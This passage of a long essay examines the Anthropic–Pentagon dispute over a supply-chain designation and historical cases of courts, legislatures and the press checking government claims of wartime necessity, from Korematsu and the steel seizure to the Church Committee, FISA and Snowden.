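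Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion, not an open refusal to sell on certain terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

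### Who should decide what the military does?

The government's main argument was about democracy. Trump wrote that decisions about how the armed forces fight belonged to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, filed a brief for the government. After Lin's decision, his *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

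There was some basis for this concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A company's staff should not decide by telephone whether a military operation can go ahead. However, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how Claude had been used in the operation. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes contract wording that Anthropic said it had offered, which disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions.

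Elected officials should decide what the military does, but that does not oblige every company to help. A company that declines a contract does not stop the Pentagon from hiring another company. The government also asked people to rely on the word "lawful", but in secret work the executive branch's own lawyers often decide what that means. The officials who ran the Cold War programmes broke the law for years before anyone outside found out. Congress could settle the matter with rules that bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

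### Is this military-civil fusion?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, told Vox that the Pentagon's threats "copy the worst aspects of China's military-civil fusion strategy". He thought forcing companies to serve the military could bring in technology quickly but would destroy the trust needed for longer partnerships. Ding also disagrees with Anthropic about China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he disputes claims that China is better at putting AI to use and the assumption that it integrates civilian and military technology faster than the United States does.

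His comparison best fits the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have made an unwilling company work for the military. The designation instead pushed Anthropic out of military work. It looks more like China's treatment of Alibaba, because the government punished a company commercially soon after its leader had criticised official policy. But Anthropic refused in public and sued the defence secretary within days. A judge then made officials produce their reasons and ruled against them. This would be almost unthinkable in China. Still, the ruling took almost six months, and a smaller company might not have survived the wait.

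Other American measures since 2025 have also drawn comparisons with China:

- *Withdrawn models.* On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A Lawfare article in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was licensing in practice.
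- *A stake in Intel.* In August 2025 Trump demanded that the head of the chipmaker Intel resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government almost 10 percent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants it had already been promised.
- *A golden share.* In June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, the government took a single share that lets the president block decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.
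- *Export revenue.* In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. That December Trump set a 25 percent share for a more powerful Nvidia chip.

| American measure | Nearest Chinese practice | What is alike | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn models | Security assessment before a public release | Officials can keep a model from the public | China checks mainly political content, under published rules |
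| Intel stake | State funds' shares in chipmakers | The government part-owns a company it regulates | No seat on Intel's board |
| Golden share in U.S. Steel | A state-backed fund's 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary | A tiny holding brings great influence | The American share concerns factories and jobs; the Chinese fund named a director of a media company |
| Share of export revenue | No close match | A company pays for official permission | China does not usually sell export licences for a percentage |

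The withdrawn models are the most troubling of these cases because the government stopped the public from using a product but had no clear rules for when it would do so. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. In this respect, Chinese companies know more about what their government requires than American ones do. There may be good reasons to delay a dangerous model, and several AI safety proposals would let the government do so, but under a law that companies could read in advance and ask a court to enforce.

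The Intel stake is less worrying because the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Western governments have often owned shares in companies. The United States, for example, bought most of General Motors during the 2009 financial crisis and sold its last shares in 2013. But the government bought its Intel stake without such a crisis and has set no date for selling it.

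### Was China the reason?

China played a minor part in the dispute with Anthropic. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned it when they announced the measures against the company. They complained about Anthropic's politics, its arrogance and the danger to American troops. The reasons Lin quoted from Michael's memorandum concerned Anthropic's conduct and the possibility that it might interfere with its own software. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited an "active military conflict", which was with Iran. Michael did mention China in public, and the wider policy of bringing AI into the armed forces quickly rests partly on rivalry with China.

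China was more prominent in the chip deals. Officials defended the Intel stake as a way to make advanced chips at home and depend less on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The payments from Nvidia and AMD are harder to defend on those grounds, because if selling a chip to China endangers the United States, taking a quarter of the price does not make the sale safer.

The Pentagon therefore never made the full race argument for controlling AI companies. It would have had to claim that China gains an advantage by compelling its companies, and that the United States could gain the same advantage by compelling its own. FDD's account of fusion would support the first claim. If Ding is right, both claims are false, and the United States already gets more from private technology companies than China does, largely because the companies want to work with it. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to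 Anthropic-DoW* quotes a Chinese commentator who concluded that idealists like Anthropic were bound to be "crushed under the wheels of power".

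## When have courts refused the plea of necessity?

The judges in the two Anthropic cases had to decide how far to trust officials' account of a danger, as judges have in many wars. A government that pleads necessity says that a danger left it no other choice, which is close to the fourth step of a race argument. Judges are least willing to check that claim during a war, when a mistake could get people killed and the army knows more than they do.

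### The detention of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt gave the army power to exclude anyone from areas it chose. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the commander on the West Coast, used this power against everyone of Japanese descent there, about 112,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens. He first ordered them to stay indoors at night, then to leave their homes and report to the army, which moved most of them to guarded camps inland. In March Congress made it a crime to disobey such orders.

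Officials had reason to be afraid. Japan had taken Hong Kong, Manila and Singapore within ten weeks of Pearl Harbor, and the American fleet was too badly damaged to protect the coast reliably.

Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke the curfew and refused to register for removal. He reported himself to the FBI, and a jury convicted him of both offences. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the curfew. They did not rule on the removal, because his two three-month sentences ran at the same time and one valid conviction was enough to sustain them. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the court could not "reject as unfounded" the judgement that some people of Japanese ancestry were disloyal and that nobody could quickly tell which. He cited only general evidence, such as Japanese-language schools and Japan's practice of treating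 many American-born children as its citizens. He even counted American discrimination, such as laws that kept Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens or owning land, as a reason for doubt, because it might have made them more attached to Japan.

Justice Frank Murphy had planned to dissent. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Justice Frank Murphy and Racial Prejudice*, Justice Felix Frankfurter persuaded him that a divided court would be disastrous in wartime. Murphy voted with the others but wrote that the curfew bore a "melancholy resemblance" to the treatment of Jews in Germany. He objected to the principle of sorting citizens by ancestry, but the treatment was very different, since Germany was by then murdering Jews by the million.

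Fred Korematsu, a Californian, was convicted of staying in his home area after the army ordered him out. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that racial restrictions required "the most rigid scrutiny", but accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. This time Murphy dissented, writing that to infer a whole group's disloyalty from a few examples was to adopt "one of the cruelest of the rationales used by our enemies".

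Murphy also checked the claim that time was short. The first removal order came nearly four months after Pearl Harbor, and the army removed the last person almost eleven months after the attack. Nobody of Japanese descent had been accused of spying or sabotage after Pearl Harbor while still free. DeWitt had called the lack of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication" that there would be some, so no evidence could have cleared them. Murphy pointed out that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months and interned only 2,000. But Britain panicked in the summer of 1940 and interned many of those it had cleared, so Hawaii is a better comparison. About 150,000 people of Japanese descent lived there, much closer to the fighting, and the government interned fewer than 2,000 of them, although it put all of Hawaii under martial law.

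Justice Robert Jackson dissented for almost the opposite reason. He thought judges could never tell whether a military order was necessary, because they had only the commander's word for it. He would not have stopped the army, but he would have refused to convict anyone for disobeying it. He argued that an order usually ends with the emergency, while a ruling that approves it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. The majority had already relied on the curfew case in this way to uphold the much harsher removal. HistoryNet quotes Justice Wiley Rutledge telling his colleagues in private that he had known when he accepted the curfew that he would "have to go along with detention".

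Justice Jackson's solution in Korematsu v. United States would have given little help to people already in the camps. He feared that later governments would use the ruling as a precedent, but none has used it to detain a whole ethnic group. Later judges used Justice Black's phrase about rigid scrutiny, from the same case, to strike down many racist laws.

The same day, in *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government must free Mitsuye Endo, a citizen from Sacramento who had asked a judge in July 1942 to release her. Officials had offered to let her leave the camp if she never returned to California, but she stayed to keep her case alive (Supreme Court Historical Society, 2026). The government admitted she was loyal. Justice William Douglas reasoned that the orders were meant to prevent spying and sabotage, and that a loyal citizen was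 by definition neither a spy nor a saboteur, so officials had no authority to hold her. He avoided the question of whether the Constitution allowed the camps.

The War Department had revoked the exclusion order the day before the ruling, according to *Loyal Nisei Can't Be Held in Camps, High Court Rules*, a press report from the time. (Nisei are the American-born children of Japanese immigrants.) Douglas had complained to Stone in November that the court was delaying the ruling while officials considered changing their policy.

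### What the government kept from the judges

In April 1943 DeWitt sent Washington a report on his reasons. "It was not that there was insufficient time," he wrote. He thought it impossible to tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, however long one took. In *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described how War Department officials, who knew the curfew case was before the Supreme Court, suggested about 55 changes to the report. They had DeWitt's sentence removed and the phrase "time was of the essence" added, then had the original copies burned. Murphy quoted the added phrase in his dissent without knowing where it came from.

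The change mattered because it affected who was competent to judge. Generals know more than judges about how soon an enemy might land, but judges routinely decide whether a person is telling the truth. A court could quickly have cleared small children, for example.

The Justice Department's lawyers had not seen the original report, but they knew of other evidence. In *Confession of Error*, Katyal, then acting solicitor general (the official who represents the government before the Supreme Court), admitted that his wartime predecessor had kept two pieces of evidence from the justices. The first was a naval intelligence report, which found that only a small share of Japanese Americans might be dangerous and that officials already knew of the worst or were holding them. The second was that the FBI and the communications regulator had discredited a story that Japanese Americans were signalling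 to submarines by radio. Government lawyers had warned at the time that silence "might approximate the suppression of evidence".

Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher whom the government had detained, found the last remaining copy of DeWitt's original report in the National Archives in 1982. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1984), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cancelled Korematsu's conviction. In Hirabayashi's case, government lawyers no longer denied that DeWitt had acted on racist views. They argued that the Supreme Court justices should have realised this in 1943, mainly from a newspaper cutting, and so would have ruled the same way with the full evidence. The appeals judges rejected this argument in 1987 and cancelled both of Hirabayashi's convictions.

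Congress began paying some compensation for lost property in 1948. In 1988 it apologised and gave each surviving internee $20,000. In its statement, which PBS reproduces, Congress blamed "racial prejudice, wartime hysteria, and a failure of political leadership". In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Korematsu ruling had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided", in an opinion upholding President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority was again accepting a weakly supported claim about security.

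### Milligan's trial

In 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, for plotting to free Confederate prisoners and start an uprising. A military commission sentenced him to death. The government argued that in wartime the president could have dangerous civilians tried this way. In 1866 all nine justices ruled that Milligan should go free, because Indiana's ordinary courts had been open throughout. Judges could establish that without military knowledge. They could also apply an 1863 law in which Congress told the army to release such prisoners if a grand jury met and did not charge them. A grand jury had met without charging Milligan.

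In Ex parte Milligan, decided in 1866 after the Civil War had ended, the Supreme Court ruled against the military trial of a civilian. Justice David Davis wrote that the Constitution applied equally in war and peace, but he admitted that wartime feeling had not allowed the calm that such a question needed. In February 1864, during the war, the Court had refused to review a military commission's sentence on Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman who had made a speech against the war. The Court again ruled against the military only after a war was over in 1946, when it held, six months after Japan surrendered, that the army's trials of civilians in Hawaii had been illegal.

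Milligan's victory protected few other people at first. In 1867 Congress allowed military trials across most of the South. When a Mississippi newspaper editor challenged his military trial, Congress took away the Supreme Court's power to hear his appeal, and the justices accepted this.

### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) is the clearest example of an American court refusing a president during a war. Steelworkers were about to strike while American troops were fighting in Korea. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, and his defence secretary warned that even a short stoppage would endanger the troops. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

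Justice Black, who had written the Korematsu ruling, asked only whether a law or the Constitution allowed Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and found that neither did. The Court therefore did not have to decide how much steel the army needed. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures, but instead let them ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. Truman had not used this less drastic option, although the union had already postponed its strike for more than 80 days at his request.

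Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that later judges have used more than Black's. He sorted a president's actions by what Congress had done:

1. *Congress has authorised the action.* The president's power is then at its greatest, and a court can stop him only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. *Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.* This is a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
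3. *Congress has opposed the action, openly or by implication.* The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress. Judges can apply this test by reading statutes, without knowing military secrets, so it avoids the difficulty he had described in the Korematsu case. But it protects Congress's powers better than it protects minorities, because DeWitt's curfew and removal orders, which Congress had backed, would fall in the first category, where the president acts with Congress's authorization.

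Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling. The strike that followed lasted 53 days and closed some ammunition plants, but the troops did not suffer the disaster his officials had predicted. The defence secretary still thought the damage was severe.

### Wiretaps without a judge

In the Keith case of 1972, named after the trial judge Damon Keith, the Nixon administration defended wiretaps that the attorney general had approved without a warrant. Prosecutors had charged three radicals with conspiracy, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Michigan. When the defence asked whether the government had listened to their calls, it admitted overhearing one of the defendants. The government argued that it had to watch domestic groups that threatened the state, that judges did not understand such threats, and that sharing the details with judges would risk leaks.

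The justices ruled 8–0 against the government. Justice Lewis Powell, who had defended such wiretaps in a newspaper article a few months before he joined the court, wrote that judges regularly handle complicated matters. If a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a judge, he thought, one might doubt that they had good reason for the wiretap. He also worried that officials could easily apply a term as vague as "domestic security" to political opponents.

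The government dropped the prosecution to avoid revealing what it had heard. Powell left open what rules should apply to foreign powers and their agents, a question Congress settled by statute six years later. His ruling also did nothing about programmes that nobody outside the government knew of, such as SHAMROCK, the collection of telegrams, which continued for three more years.

### Interrogation in Israel

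Israel's Supreme Court gave the fullest discussion of whether a democracy may use its enemies' methods. In the 1990s, security service interrogators shook some Palestinian suspects violently, deprived them of sleep, or tied them to a low, tilted chair with a sack over the head and loud music playing. The government said these interrogations had prevented bombings. The court had turned away earlier petitions, and in 1996, a year of deadly bus bombings, it let interrogators resume using force on one suspect.

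In September 1999, during a calmer period, nine judges unanimously ruled these methods illegal. Aharon Barak, the court's president, began with the terrorism Israel faced and did not dispute that the methods might have saved lives. He based the decision on the narrower point that no law gave interrogators more power than ordinary police, who may question suspects only by reasonable means. An interrogator on trial could raise the plea of necessity that Ignatieff mentioned, but the government could not use it to authorize the methods in advance.

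Barak then wrote that it was the fate of a democracy that "not all practices employed by its enemies are open before it". It sometimes had to fight "with one hand tied behind its back", but he thought it still had the upper hand, because the rule of law and individual liberty were part of its security and made it stronger. Someone could accept the limit on a democracy's practices as a moral claim even if restraint led to deaths. Whether the rule of law and liberty make a democracy stronger is a factual question, and Barak gave no evidence for his answer. The ruling does not depend on that answer, since the methods were illegal without a statute even if they worked.

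The judgment left three ways for force to continue. Parliament could pass a law allowing it, within the limits of Israel's basic law on human dignity, interrogators could plead necessity if prosecuted, and the attorney general could decide in advance what kinds of case he would not prosecute. Parliament never passed such a law. The security service stopped the routine use of these methods but kept using force in what it called necessity interrogations. In 2017 and 2018 the Supreme Court refused to order prosecutions in two such cases. By then the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, had counted more than a thousand complaints and no prosecutions. In practice, the exception Barak had described for individuals came close to being the general permission he had refused to grant.

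### Detention without trial in Britain

After the September 2001 attacks, the British Parliament let the government imprison foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them, often because they might be tortured at home. Ministers had to declare a public emergency to set aside the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. They held fewer than twenty people, mostly in London's Belmarsh prison.

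In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, because they thought ministers and Parliament were better placed to judge that, but they found that the law did not make sense as a response. It did not let ministers detain British citizens, who could be just as dangerous. It also let foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, even one as close as France, where they could still plot. Lord Hoffmann denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation at all, and wrote that the real threat came "not from terrorism but from laws like these".

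The majority's method let judges test a security measure without deciding how great the danger was. If a measure leaves out people who pose the same risk, either they are not dangerous enough to detain or the government has another way of dealing with them. Seven months after the ruling, four men, three of them born in Britain, killed 52 people in London, which showed that the judges had been right that the danger did not come only from foreigners.

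Under Britain's Human Rights Act, the judges could declare the law incompatible with the convention but could not strike it down, and most of the men stayed in detention until March 2005. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which could include long curfews and limits on whom a suspect met. These were milder, but Parliament addressed the discrimination against foreigners by letting ministers impose the orders on British citizens too.

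### Tariffs under an emergency law

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to tax imports from almost every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main law behind American sanctions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not allow tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the majority held that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress.

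The justices did not reject Trump's claim that there was an emergency. Roberts wrote, "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*). By the time of the ruling, the government had collected more than $130 billion, and it announced replacement tariffs within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The ruling still made a difference because the law behind the replacement tariffs, unlike the emergency law, limits them to 15 percent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

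### Do judges defer more in wartime?

A few famous cases cannot show how courts usually rule in a crisis. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) used data on every civil rights and liberties case the court had decided over about six decades. Wartime and peacetime cases differ in many ways, including which justices were on the court, so the researchers compared cases that were as alike as possible except for the war. They found that when the country was in a crisis, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against people claiming rights in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. They found no such effect in cases about the war itself.

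*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* suggests an explanation. In cases about the war, the justices may ask whether the president and Congress have acted together, much as Jackson proposed, rather than weigh rights against security. The steel, tariff and Endo rulings fit this explanation well.

The result does not mean that judges resist governments in wartime. Far fewer cases concern the war than other matters, so an effect on them would be harder to detect. Some war cases also have no peacetime equivalent. No president attempted the mass removal of an ethnic group in 1935, for example, so nobody can say how the justices would have treated it. The finding about other cases is more worrying for someone who expects a long contest, because a defendant whose case has nothing to do with the war may lose because of it, and the ruling then remains a precedent. Epstein and colleagues therefore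 advise judges to give such precedents less weight in peacetime.

### What courts need in order to act

| Ruling | State of the danger | What the judges had to decide | Position of the legislature | Did the government win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korematsu (1944) | War continuing | Whether the army needed to remove a whole group | Supported the removal | Yes |
| Endo (1944) | War continuing, policy ending | Whether the orders covered a loyal citizen | Silent on detention | No |
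| Milligan (1866) | Over | Whether ordinary courts had been open | Had required release without a charge | No |
| Steel seizure (1952) | War continuing | Whether any law allowed it | Had rejected such a power | No |
| Keith (1972) | Some bombings at home | Whether a judge had to approve wiretaps | Had left the question open | No |
| Interrogation, Israel (1999) | A calmer period | Whether any law allowed force | Silent | No |
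| Detention, Britain (2004) | Emergency accepted | Whether the law fitted the threat | Had passed the law | No |
| Tariffs (2026) | Emergencies not reviewed | Whether "regulate" includes taxing | Had not mentioned tariffs | No |

The government won the only case in the table that depended on military need. It lost where judges could answer a narrower question using a statute, an admitted fact or the measure's own logic. A statute is especially useful because judges who rely on one are not claiming to know more about security than the government, and the legislature can change the law if the judges are wrong. Only the British judges ruled against a measure that a legislature had clearly approved, and they relied on another law that the same Parliament had passed.

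Judges also cannot rule until someone brings a case. A week after the Keith ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to the army's files on civilians, because the people suing could not show that the files had done them any specific harm. The defendants in the Keith case learned of the wiretap only because they were on trial. Most of the people whom the FBI and CIA secretly targeted were never charged, so they had no such chance to find out.

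Third, courts need access to the facts. In Anthropic's case in San Francisco, Judge Lin had undisputed evidence about how Claude works and a memorandum setting out the officials' reasons. The judges in the Korematsu case had a report that officials had altered. Britain has tried to solve the problem of secret evidence by appointing lawyers with security clearance to argue for the suspect. These lawyers can challenge the government's claims, but once they have seen the secret material, they usually may not discuss the case with the suspect, who may be the only person able to explain that material.

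A court depends on officials to obey it. In May 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Lincoln had no power to suspend habeas corpus and that the army had to produce John Merryman, a Maryland prisoner. The commander of the fort where Merryman was held refused, and Taney wrote that he could do no more, because the army was stronger than any force he could send. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and the army held Merryman for several more weeks.

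## What have legislatures, the press and insiders achieved?

In the United States, burglars, reporters, senators and reluctant officials have exposed or stopped several secret programmes that no ordinary court had reviewed. Most had already run for more than a decade, and officials later revived some of the practices, often backed by a new law or legal opinion.

### From a burglary to a Senate inquiry

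On 8 March 1971 eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. Their leader, the physics professor William Davidon, wanted proof of his suspicion that the FBI was trying to silence protesters. The group posted copies to newspapers and members of Congress. The attorney general asked the *Washington Post* not to print anything from the files, but the paper published some of their contents on 24 March. In one file, an FBI official recommended more interviews with dissenters to "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles". Another page carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Hoover closed the programme of that name in April because he feared more exposure. A television reporter, Carl Stern, sued to find out what the word meant and obtained the first documents in December 1973.

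The burglars committed a crime, and the FBI never caught them. A lawful route would probably have failed, because almost nobody outside the FBI knew what to ask for. But the burglars could expose only the files of one small office, and the CIA's and NSA's programmes stayed secret for several more years.

On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement. He had learned part of the contents of the "family jewels", a file of possibly illegal activities that the CIA's then director had ordered staff to compile in 1973. *‘An act of insanity and national humiliation’* (Trenta, 2018) uses White House papers to trace how President Ford's aides responded. Henry Kissinger, Ford's national security adviser, wanted to "head off" a full investigation by Congress. Ford set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller and limited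 it to activities inside the United States, which excluded the plots to kill foreign leaders. When Colby, the CIA's director, testified, Rockefeller asked him whether he really had to present all this material.

Ford then gave the secret away himself when he told journalists at a lunch on 16 January 1975 that a less carefully chosen commission might have exposed things "like assassination". He asked them not to print it, but Daniel Schorr of CBS learned of the remark and broadcast the story. The commission's staff director insisted on looking into the plots and drafted a chapter about them, but the White House kept it out of the published report.

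The Senate had more freedom. On 27 January 1975 it voted 82 to 4 to hold its own inquiry, led by Frank Church. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, about 150 staff and the power to compel testimony. It interviewed some 800 people and examined 110,000 documents. The White House promised to cooperate but sent documents slowly and incompletely. According to Trenta, Kissinger told Church at a dinner party that Nixon's secrets were mild compared with those of Democratic presidents. One investigator recalled having very little time to read files while a guard stood beside him. In November Ford asked the committee not to publish its findings on assassination, but it published them anyway.

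Opponents had argued that politicians could not keep secrets. In *Interview with Former US Senator Gary Hart*, Hart, a member of the committee, told Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, that he knew of only one or two leaks during the inquiry and the many years of oversight that followed. Hart was defending his own work, but Robarge could have challenged him. The House of Representatives had more trouble with its own inquiry. In January 1976 it voted to keep the report secret, but Schorr passed a copy to a New York newspaper, which printed it.

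The inquiries also became less popular after gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975. Officials blamed public disclosures about intelligence work, but a magazine and an Athens newspaper, not the Church Committee, had published Welch's name.

### The new rules of 1976 to 1978

Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines for the FBI that took effect in April 1976. Agents could look into an allegation for 90 days. To open a full investigation of a domestic group, and to recruit new informants in it, they needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that its members might use force and break federal law. The Justice Department would review each full investigation every year. The number of domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to about 4,900 in March 1976 and 626 that September. Much of the fall came before the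 guidelines took effect, so publicity and a new FBI director were partly responsible.

Levi's rules would have stopped the FBI's long investigation of the NAACP, which never produced such facts. But Congress considered a statute for the FBI and never passed one, so later attorneys general could loosen the guidelines on their own, as they did in 1983 and 2002. Since 2008 agents have been able to open an "assessment" of a person or group, and use informants in it, without any factual basis for suspicion. They opened more than 80,000 assessments in two years, and only about one in 25 led to a fuller investigation.

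In February 1976 Ford issued an executive order that barred government employees from engaging in political assassination or conspiring to do so, but did not define the term. Trenta argues that the vagueness was deliberate. Levi and many members of Congress wanted a statute, but Ford's aides preferred an order that future presidents could interpret. Nobody has since shown that the CIA tried to poison a foreign leader, so the ban may have stopped plots like those against Castro. But it did not prevent targeted killings. After 2001 American drones killed thousands of suspected militants, and in 2020 one killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Government lawyers argued that killing an enemy in self-defence or in an armed conflict is not assassination.

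Before the inquiry, a few senior members of Congress supervised the CIA and asked it few questions. Hart later said there had been no official oversight at all. A law of December 1974 required the president to approve each covert action personally and report it to Congress, so a president could no longer claim that he had not known. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee on 19 May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. In January 1986, however, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell the committees. They learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

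The most detailed reform was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had approved national security wiretaps without asking a judge. Under the act, the government needs an order from a special court whose judges meet in secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what an application must contain: a description of the target, sworn facts showing that the target is a foreign power or its agent, the kind of messages wanted, a time limit, and a plan for protecting information about Americans. The judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the claim about the target. Congress made it a crime for officials to wiretap outside these rules. As far as anyone knows, the government mostly obeyed the act for the next 23 years.

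### Warrantless wiretapping after 2001

On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without orders from the FISA court when it suspected a link to terrorism. The programme, called Stellarwind, also collected phone and internet records in bulk. Officials argued that the court was too slow, but FISA already let them start listening in an emergency and ask a judge afterwards. Congress was also amending the act that month at their request, yet they did not ask for the other powers they wanted. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later said that members of Congress had advised that these would be difficult to get.

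The new oversight committees could do little because officials briefed only a few of their leaders on the wiretapping programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could not judge the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer, which the secrecy rules forbade. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove that he had objected. Congress as a whole learned of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005. The newspaper had known about it for about a year but held the story at the government's request.

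The surveillance court began to supervise the wiretapping in January 2007. Congress then legalised much of it, first in a temporary law that August and then in 2008, and protected the phone companies from lawsuits. The 2008 law's main power, Section 702, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. A judge approves the general procedures once a year. Press exposure brought the programme under a court and a public law, but did not restore the 1978 rule that a judge must approve each target.

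### What the court's approval rate shows

Between 1979 and 2012 the government made almost 34,000 applications to the surveillance court, which rejected 11. Critics concluded that the judges approved whatever came before them.

The court's high approval rate is weaker evidence of a weak court than it seems, because careful lawyers who know what a strict court will accept would also get most of their applications approved. Government lawyers discuss a draft with the court's staff and withdraw or change it if a judge is likely to refuse. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, counted these changes for three months in 2013 and found that 24.4 percent of applications had needed substantial ones. Judges also approve nearly all ordinary criminal wiretaps.

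Checking wiretap applications against their supporting files is a better test. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. Four had no file of supporting documents, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors. Officials later judged almost all of these errors to be minor. Still, the judges had not caught them, because they heard only from the government and usually did not see the underlying evidence.

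The court's handling of phone records is more troubling than its approval rate. From 2006 its judges repeatedly ordered companies to hand over the records of nearly all their customers' calls, under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. No one argued the other side, and the public could not read the orders.

### Snowden and the end of bulk collection

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the phone records, publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir", adding "not wittingly". Secrecy rules prevented Wyden from correcting him. On 5 June the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given its reporters.

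People whose records the NSA had collected could now sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law did not allow bulk collection. The law expired on 1 June because the Senate could not agree on a renewal. The next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and made the NSA ask for those connected to a particular suspect. The act also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. Bulk collection stopped that November. The NSA gave up the narrower programme in 2019, after finding that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive.

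Snowden's disclosure was essential to this result, but it also had drawbacks. He took a very large number of documents, many of them about spying on foreign governments, which is the NSA's job. Officials said some targets changed how they communicated, though outsiders cannot measure the damage. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. A person can reasonably think he was right to reveal the phone programme but wrong to take so many other documents.

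### The record of sunset clauses

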